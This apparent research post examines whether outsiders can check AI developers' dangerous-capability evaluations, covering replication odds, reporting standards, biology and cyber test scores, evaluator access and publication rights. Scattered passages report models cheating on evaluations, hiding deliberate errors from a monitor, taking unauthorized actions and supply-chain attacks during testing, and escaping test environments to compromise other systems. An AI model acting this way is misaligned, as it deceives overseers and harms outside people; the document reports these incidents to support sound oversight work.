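| 70% | 70% | 60% | 73% | 64% |

If careless developers are careless everywhere, the row with 50% is the right one, and a successful replication is quite reassuring. If the only flaw is weak elicitation on danger tests, the row with 95% twice is the right one, and public scores provide no evidence. The last row fits agentic coding tests, where honest developers' scores often fail to replicate because the outsider used a different scaffold. A failure there should lower confidence by about 6 points, not 26.

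Many replications might seem to solve the problem. With the original numbers, ten successes in a row would raise confidence from 70% to 88% if each were independent evidence. But they all come from the same developer. Suppose half of the unsound developers take as much care with public scores as the sound ones, so that their scores replicate 95% of the time, and the other half manage 75%. The average is still 85%, and one success still gives 72%. Ten successes now give only 81%, and no number of successes can raise it above

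0.70 / (0.70 + 0.15) = 82%

More replications of public scores eventually rule out developers who are careless in all their evaluations, but they cannot distinguish a sound developer from one that is careless only in the evaluations it does not disclose.

Confidence in the conclusion also differs from confidence in the process, because an unsound process can still reach the right conclusion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sound process reaches the right conclusion about a threshold 90% of the time and an unsound one 60% of the time, since most models may be well below the threshold anyway. The chance that the conclusion is right is then 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.60, or 81.0%, before the replication and 81.7% after a single success.

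### Which danger tests outsiders can rerun

Public scores would support a threshold conclusion more directly if the conclusion rested on public tests. In the table below, a test is "public" if its creators have published the tasks. It is "partly public" if the developer modified a published test, or if an outside organization owns the test and publishes its own scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) is the source for the tests listed for the two 2025 models.

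| Model and evidence | Public | Partly public | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025: chemistry and biology | LAB-Bench (3 parts), WMDP (2 parts) | Virology Capabilities Test | None |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025: chemistry and biology | LAB-Bench (4 parts) | Virology Capabilities Test | Long-form virology, bioweapons knowledge, creative biology, short computational biology tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026: High level for biology | None | Virology Capabilities Test, open-ended ProtocolQA | Tacit knowledge, TroubleshootingBench |
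| GPT-6 Astra, 2026: Critical level for biology | None | None | Virus shell (AAV), SHP2 protein, coronavirus cell entry, phage evolution |

LAB-Bench is a set of biology research tasks from the nonprofit FutureHouse. Its ProtocolQA section tests whether a model can fix a faulty lab procedure. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers similar problems in virology. The table leaves out expert red-teaming and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. The table of contents in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview lists expert red-teaming, two uplift trials, and only one automated test for CB-2. Counting the red-teaming and uplift trials would make the undisclosed share larger.

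The three cards are too few to establish a trend, but there is reason to expect one. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models score near the maximum on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk, with VCT an exception. Outsiders can still replicate scores on such tests, but developers can't use them to show that a model is below a threshold. For that they need harder tests, which they keep private to avoid contamination and, in some cases, to avoid publishing dangerous information.

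In July, one of OpenAI's three tests for the Critical level required the model to design DNA sequences using tasks from a published benchmark, Nucleobench, and compared the designs with those of a freely available program. OpenAI retired the test in September because another AI model graded the answers, so Astra could have scored well by copying that model's mistakes. The new tests use unpublished laboratory measurements. They are probably better tests, but outsiders can check less of the evidence.

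For Astra's cybersecurity evaluation, by contrast, OpenAI retired three older evaluations, including the internal one it had used for the Critical level, and adopted four public benchmarks. It also added two internal benchmarks, had its own experts try to break into hardened browsers and operating systems, and included tests by the security company Irregular. Outsiders can therefore rerun much of the automated evidence for the Critical rating. But the definition of Critical refers to well-protected real systems, so the expert tests are the most relevant evidence, and they are also the hardest to repeat.

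Astra's biology results show how much room for error each conclusion has:

| Level | Test | Indicative threshold | Astra | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | VCT | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| High | Open-ended ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| High | Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| High | TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Critical | Virus shell (AAV) | 0.600 | 0.528 | – |
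| Critical | SHP2 protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| Critical | Coronavirus cell entry | 0.75 | 0.45 | – |
| Critical | Phage evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | – |

For the Critical tests, the table gives the better score where OpenAI tested both the ordinary model and a helpful-only one. The two versions scored about the same, so refusals don't explain the low results. Astra is well short of the mark on three of the four tests, so only very weak elicitation could hide a Critical model there. It is much closer on the virus-shell test, where a smaller failure of elicitation could hide one. At the High level, Astra passes three of the four marks, but only two if refusals count as failures. OpenAI treats the model as High as a precaution, resolving the doubt against its own interest.

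### What developers report about these tests

If outsiders can't rerun a test, the best substitute is a good description of it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for describing chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It cites earlier cases in which companies controlled the evidence about their own products, such as Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests and Merck's concealment of data on the drug Vioxx.

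STREAM has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives. They cover the threat a test relates to, how its makers built and scored it, how the developer elicited the model's abilities, the results, the comparison with human performance, and the interpretation. STREAM rates the report rather than the test, so a report on a poor test can get full marks if it describes the test well. McCaslin and colleagues warn that even a very detailed report may not allow replication, because the model version, scaffold or questions may be private.

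In October 2025 Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report met 16 at least partly, including 8 in full. No report met the other seven. Descriptions of individual tests were much less complete than the best practice across all three:

- OpenAI's description of ProtocolQA met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and its description of a set of long-form biorisk questions met 8 of 22.
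- Anthropic's most complete description met 11 of 23.
- Google DeepMind's most complete descriptions met 5 of 19.

Google DeepMind used the most public tests but gave the least complete descriptions. Its report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the other three. An outsider could have replicated the scores on the public tests without learning how the model compared with experts.

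The criteria that no report met include an example question, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The missing example questions are hard to excuse because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, had recommended in March 2025 that reports include one for each benchmark, with any hazardous details removed (*Preliminary Reporting Tiers*, 2025). Without one, readers of the Opus 4 report couldn't tell whether a 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge required the model to recall facts or to plan.

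The missing elicitation details matter more for trust in a threshold conclusion. Without them, readers can't tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak attempt to elicit its capabilities, and the developer's incentives favor a weak attempt.

The study covers only three reports. Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed, so typical reporting at the time was probably worse. The ratings involve some judgment, although two analysts rated most tests independently and the companies could object. Reporting has since improved in at least one respect. Reed and colleagues noted that OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally and suggested publishing them. The Astra card gives one for every current biology test.

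### When outsiders rerun danger tests

A few outsiders have run the same tests for dangerous capabilities as developers. A gap between their scores means something different here than on an ordinary benchmark, because one valid success shows that a model can do something, while a failure may only mean that the tester didn't find the right approach. If an outsider scores higher than the developer, the developer probably didn't elicit the model's full ability, and a conclusion that the model is below a threshold is in doubt. If the outsider scores lower, the most likely reason is a weaker setup, and the conclusion stands.

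The best matched pairs are for VCT, because SecureBio tests some models before release and publishes its own scores. OpenAI measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 55.5% and SecureBio measured it at 53.5%. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI turned off its biology filters for the tests and suggested ways to elicit the model's abilities, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

For Astra, the published scores are not directly comparable. SecureBio reported 57.8% after leaving out the questions that the model refused. OpenAI reported 55.8% with refusals counted as wrong and 63.1% with refusals counted as right. The difference between OpenAI's two figures implies that Astra refused 7.3% of the questions, so OpenAI's score by SecureBio's rule would be

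55.78 / (100 − 7.33) = 60.2%

| Model | OpenAI (%) | SecureBio (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5 | 53.5 | +2.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, refusals left out | 60.2 | 57.8 | +2.4 |

Both gaps are small, but chance may not fully explain them. SecureBio measured GPT-5.5 at 52.0% ± 0.3 points over at least ten runs. If that margin is a standard error, single runs vary by about one point, and chance would produce a 2-point gap only about one time in twenty. For Sol, OpenAI used 350 questions, while SecureBio's test had 322 in April. If the 350 include all 322, Sol would have had to answer 22 of the 28 extra questions correctly to account for the gap. For Astra, OpenAI also used 322 questions and the gap remained, so prompts, tools or a slightly different version of the model seem more likely causes.

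In both pairs, the developer got the higher score, which is the opposite of what weak elicitation would produce. This is the best available evidence that OpenAI makes a real effort on danger tests, although it covers only two models and one test. OpenAI also had little to lose from a high score on this test, because both scores are far above the 31% mark and it had already been treating its models as High. SecureBio isn't entirely independent, since it asks some companies to cover the cost of its assessments.

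VCT also provides an example of an accurate score that hid an improvement. In its o3 card, OpenAI used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio's version requires the model to identify every correct answer, and Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% on it and o1 scored 35%. An exact rerun of OpenAI's test would have reproduced the tie and missed that o3 was considerably better. SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 card came out, and OpenAI has since adopted it.

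Outside scores on other public biology tests mostly also show that the models are very capable. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* ran models released up to April 2025 ten times each on several tests, including WMDP and part of LAB-Bench. On the text-only questions in VCT, o3 did twice as well as expert virologists. These results support developers' decisions to treat such models as risky. They don't help check claims that a model is below a higher threshold, because those claims rest on other tests.

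Cybersecurity has many outside scores, but few can be matched well with developers' own scores. CAISI now lists Cybench among its historical tests. On ExploitBench, CAISI measured Claude Opus 4.8 at 38.1% with the system's safeguards off, close to the 40% that Labellerr lists. OpenAI's 100% for Astra isn't comparable with CAISI's scores, because OpenAI combines the best results of five attempts and gives full credit for any attempt that runs the attacker's code.

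OpenAI also thinks contamination may have raised Astra's ExploitBench score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it remembered from training. Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so it would be a reason to doubt a Critical rating but not a lower one. To address this, OpenAI built a version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws.

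CAISI replicated GLM-5.2's public scores, but those scores did not measure how dangerous the model was. Z.ai had reported no results on cybersecurity, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI had no published scores to check in those areas. In CAISI's own tests, the model's cyber abilities were level with those of Claude Opus 4.6. The model refused none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits.

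The outside evidence on Astra's cyber abilities is less alarming than OpenAI's Critical rating, which by definition requires success against hardened systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." Irregular may have used tougher targets or elicited less from the model, and the model's failures in those tests don't cancel successes that OpenAI saw elsewhere. If OpenAI overestimated Astra's cyber abilities, it applied safeguards that the model didn't need. An underestimate on an unpublished biology test would leave a dangerous model with safeguards that are too weak, and replicating the model's public scores would not reveal the error.

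## What access would let outsiders check a threshold conclusion

Few outsiders have the access needed to check a conclusion that a model is below a threshold. The checker has to try to beat the developer's score, using the real tasks, a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and enough time to improve the setup. Government institutes and a few nonprofits get versions with safeguards off, but they seldom seem to get the developer's private tests, and much of what they find never becomes public.

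### Settings and transcripts

The easiest improvement would be for developers to publish the settings of their danger tests as fully as those of their coding tests. Readers could then judge how hard the developer tried to get the model's best performance. They would still have to trust the description, and they couldn't tell how much better the model would have done with a larger budget. Full instructions for getting a model's best work in biology could also help people misuse it.

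Reed and colleagues explain that under the STREAM reporting standard, a developer can withhold a sensitive detail and still get credit for it if a third party attests to it. On OpenAI's virus-shell test, an attester could confirm what hardware and tools the models had without revealing any sequences. An attestation doesn't show that a test was good, though. Someone could truthfully have attested that Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, but METR had to read the questions to discover how coarse the answer options were.

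Stored transcripts reveal problems that a description of the evaluation would miss, such as crashed runs or leaked answers. Undetected cheating on a test of dangerous capabilities makes a model look more dangerous than it is, and crashed runs make it look safer. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it manually reviews the evaluations it publishes.

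An auditor wouldn't have to read every transcript. If a fault affects a share f of the runs, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once needs a random sample of

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

transcripts. That is 29 for a fault in 10% of runs, which is how often SWE-agent submitted no fix with GPT-4o. It is 59 for a fault in 5% of runs and 299 for a fault in 1%. The auditor has to draw the sample, because a developer could leave out the awkward cases.

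Transcripts of a biology test contain the tasks and perhaps hazardous instructions, so only a few vetted people could read them. They also can't show how the model would have performed with a better scaffold. They are unreliable evidence of whether it underperformed on purpose, since Astra hid most of its deliberate errors from a monitor when told to.

### A proposal to audit every release score

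A proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026 calls for outside auditors to measure all the scores that developers publish at release. Its author, who also wrote OpenAI's post about the faults in SWE-bench Verified, complains that developers keep changing their methods. Anthropic averaged its score on that benchmark over 5 runs for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 again for Opus 4.7. OpenAI used only 477 of the 500 tasks.

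Under the proposal, a developer would give an auditor access to the model at least a week before release and say which benchmarks to run. The auditor would use a standard setup, plus the developer's own scaffold on request, and publish the results at launch. Developers could also share their private tests with the auditor, which would run them on other companies' models without releasing the tasks. Auditors would ideally be nonprofits with several funders and no developers on their boards.

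The model for outside checks is Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. A Volvo earned the top rating five months after carmakers protested that no car could.

Such audits would settle many arguments about test setups, and would cost little for simple benchmarks. They would also have exposed the switch between two versions of o3, as long as the auditor tested the version that customers later got. According to the proposal, it is hard to verify that the two versions match.

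But public scores are weak evidence about capability thresholds no matter who measures them. The comparison with crash tests also works less well for dangerous capabilities. Every car hits the same barrier at the same speed, but a model's score on a danger test depends on how much effort the tester puts into elicitation, and a standard setup limits that effort. The proposal's private tests are therefore its most useful part for checking a threshold conclusion.

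### Running the developer's private tests

An outsider with the virus-shell sequences could give Astra better tools and see whether its score rises to OpenAI's mark. A valid score above the mark would undermine OpenAI's conclusion. A serious attempt that fell short would support it much better than another replication on GPQA Diamond would. Neither result would show whether skill at predicting how virus shells assemble is good evidence of the ability to build a weapon.

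This access is harder to arrange than a public rerun. The tasks may belong to someone else, as Dyno's sequences do. Every extra copy also makes a leak more likely, and a leaked test soon stops being held out.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that outside testing has to protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's held-out tasks. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) describes how those tasks can leak when a tester uses a developer's API, because the developer receives every question and can log it. ARC Prize refused to run its private puzzles on Fable 5 for much the same reason.

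Outsiders can test open-weight models without showing their tasks to the developer. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran them on servers it controlled, so the developers never saw the PortBench tasks. For a closed model, the evaluator and the developer would need an environment that both trust, or one would have to trust the other.

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's questions private but publishing its design, including what it measures and the evidence that it does so. The College Board does this with the SAT. Developers could do the same now for tests of dangerous capabilities, without giving anyone new access.

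Taylor (2026), who set up CAISI at NIST, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* for more openness than this, with standardized safety benchmarks that are public. Anyone could rerun those, but a public test hard enough to rule out that a model has reached the higher thresholds might not stay hard for long, and its tasks might themselves be hazardous.

### Versions with the safeguards off

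Developers are much more likely to give outsiders a model without its safeguards than to share their private tests. They "frequently" give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. For GPT-5, Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists CAISI, UK AISI and Microsoft's red team among the testers. At least one outside tester could use two versions of the model, one with its filters off and one that had not been trained to refuse (or had no safety training at all).

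CAISI's July 2026 scores for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 come from versions with the system-level safeguards off, but the models could still refuse on their own, so a low score could partly reflect refusals. Testing a helpful-only version mostly rules that out.

Neither version helps much if the tester has no time to improve the setup. No outside tester had continuous access to GPT-5 for more than three weeks before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators often have too little time, information and model access, which makes their results less rigorous. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* says the same of CAISI, METR and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception.

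Testers also need large computing budgets, because UK AISI has found that raising the limits on an agent changes its measured capability. Each attempt at AISI's simulated attack on a company network can use up to 100 million tokens, so ten attempts could use a billion. At Fable 5.2's list price for output, that would cost $40,000, though most of the tokens would probably be cheaper input tokens. A government could afford this, but many academics could not.

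A model that recognizes a test might also behave differently during it. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need "white-box" access to the model's internal workings. Such access would reveal more of the developer's trade secrets than any other kind described so far.

The most serious drawback of outside access is the security risk. During a routine cyber evaluation at UK AISI, AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. UK AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other systems depend on. By October, UK AISI had tightened the security of its tests, but some work remained.

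Keeping the tests inside the companies would not have removed the danger of a model escaping. Holz notes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also got out of their test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. Nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified those incidents. Still, more testers would mean more places where a powerful model could escape, so it makes sense to limit the riskiest tests to a few well-secured institutions.

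### What the government institutes have published

CAISI made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. That autumn the US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published a report on each. Epoch AI later failed to replicate that Claude model's GPQA score.

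In 2026 UK AISI published several results on named US models, mostly about hacking or misbehavior:

- Claude Mythos Preview improved significantly on multi-step attack simulations.
- GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of those simulations from start to finish.
- GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

UK AISI also tested pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 for willingness to sabotage safety research. Its blog has no comparable 2026 post on whether a named frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon. Such results may be too sensitive to publish, but biology is also where developers have the most reason not to try hard to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing.

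CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The public has seen detailed results from far fewer. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* notes that the administration did not disclose the terms of the agreements.

Government testers have seldom published developers' scores alongside their own. CAISI did so for Chinese models, and its GLM-5.2 report has a row for the developer's results in every section. The same report gives scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without any figures from Anthropic or OpenAI, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 has none from Moonshot. For US models, readers who want to compare the two have to find the developer's score themselves and check that the settings are comparable. CAISI could easily fix this by adding a column for developers' scores.

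The US government may soon publish fewer AI evaluations. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Senator Ted Budd then wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (letter released with his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). CAISI published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, but both are Chinese models, so the reports don't show that it can still publish a full evaluation of an American one.

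The order sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Developers who take part give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that outsiders could not catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on developers' money, act as assessors.

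The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The government may therefore learn more about American models than before, while the public learns less.

All of this testing depends on the developers' consent, except for models with public weights. Since August 2, 2026, however, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself, either to check compliance when a developer's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

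In principle, the Commission could use this power to investigate a doubtful threshold conclusion over a developer's objections. But the Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, so its findings might stay largely private. The EU's code of practice separately asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't define the word.

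### Whether evaluators are free to publish bad news

Companies promised more access in September 2026. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test models before release.

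In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and evaluators ask that evaluators have the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors and be able to go directly to its board. Under their conditions, companies could redact findings only temporarily and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy. Evaluators could accept payment that doesn't depend on their findings, but should have no other significant business with the company.

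The last condition could be awkward for some testers. The chief executives of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis signed the letter in a personal capacity, and both firms have commercial ties to the AI industry. How strict the condition is depends on what counts as "significant."

METR's arrangements show what access is already possible. In early 2026, it assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI by testing the companies' most capable internal models and reading the models' raw reasoning. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free tokens. According to METR's account of the terms, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, companies could veto the disclosure of non-public evidence but had no editorial control.

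Companies that can veto what evidence an outside review publishes could hide a great deal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) addresses this by stating that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers then have to trust METR on this rather than the companies. Every outside review with redactions should include such a statement.

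Evaluators who get free access still depend on the developer. Of the 15 model evaluations that METR lists from March 2023 to September 22, 2026, it did 12 in partnership with a developer. The other three covered open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. METR would find it much harder to test a closed model in depth if the developer stopped cooperating. A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* mentions evaluators who worry about losing access if they speak out. The post itself argues that outside evaluations have ended up helping the AI companies.

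A calculation with invented numbers shows why the right to publish matters. Suppose again that a reader is 70% confident in a developer's process. Three evaluators review it, and each independently judges it favorably 90% of the time if the process is sound and 40% of the time if it isn't.

| What the reader sees | Confidence afterward |
|---|---|
| One evaluator, who would have published either way, is favorable | 84% |
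| All three must publish, and all are favorable | 96% |
| The developer releases one favorable review and can hide the others | 75% |

In the last case, at least one of the three reviews will be favorable 99.9% of the time if the process is sound and 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³) if it isn't. The reader may therefore learn little from the published review, even if it is honest and competent. A developer could prevent this by naming the reviewers in advance and letting all of them publish.

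Evaluators can also be criticized for their own views. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Using evaluators with different funders and opinions would help, as would publishing their disagreements, which the open letter also asks for. Government testers are not a neutral alternative, because CAISI has its own interest in how American and Chinese models compare.

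### Delay and other objections

Developers can fairly object that testing takes time. The LessWrong proposal is for a week, and the executive order allows up to 30 days. (Gizmodo reports that an earlier draft allowed 90.) Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 a little over two months apart, so a 30-day wait would take up nearly half that time. Developers can shorten the delay by giving testers an early version, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, but then outsiders haven't tested the model customers get.

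Skipping the tests can cause delays too. The US government restricted Fable 5 on June 12, three days after its release, because its cybersecurity safeguards could be bypassed. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that users got the model back on July 1. Another week of outside testing might have found the problem with less disruption.

The risk of leaks is a better argument for restricting who gets access than for refusing it to everyone. UK AISI and CAISI already handle dangerous models, and both can publish a score without publishing the biology tasks behind it. Independent researchers have a weaker case for access to the most hazardous material. They also face other obstacles, such as the threat of lawsuits for breaking a developer's terms of service. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* records calls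 for a legal safe harbor for research into AI risks.

Outside review could also reassure people more than it should. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that outsiders' results are useful now that companies have committed to giving them access. METR, for example, saw Anthropic's survey questions but still had to rely on its own tests.

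Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing is premature for a related reason: companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or refute. Cotra is writing about loss of control over AI, a danger with no settled measure, but much the same is true of Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which isn't tied to any particular score.

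OpenAI's indicative thresholds are closer to a claim an auditor could check, because each gives a number for a particular test. STREAM goes further and asks developers to say what results would prove their overall conclusion wrong and whether they decided this before testing. A developer could write down those results before giving an evaluator the model, and the evaluator could then try to produce them.
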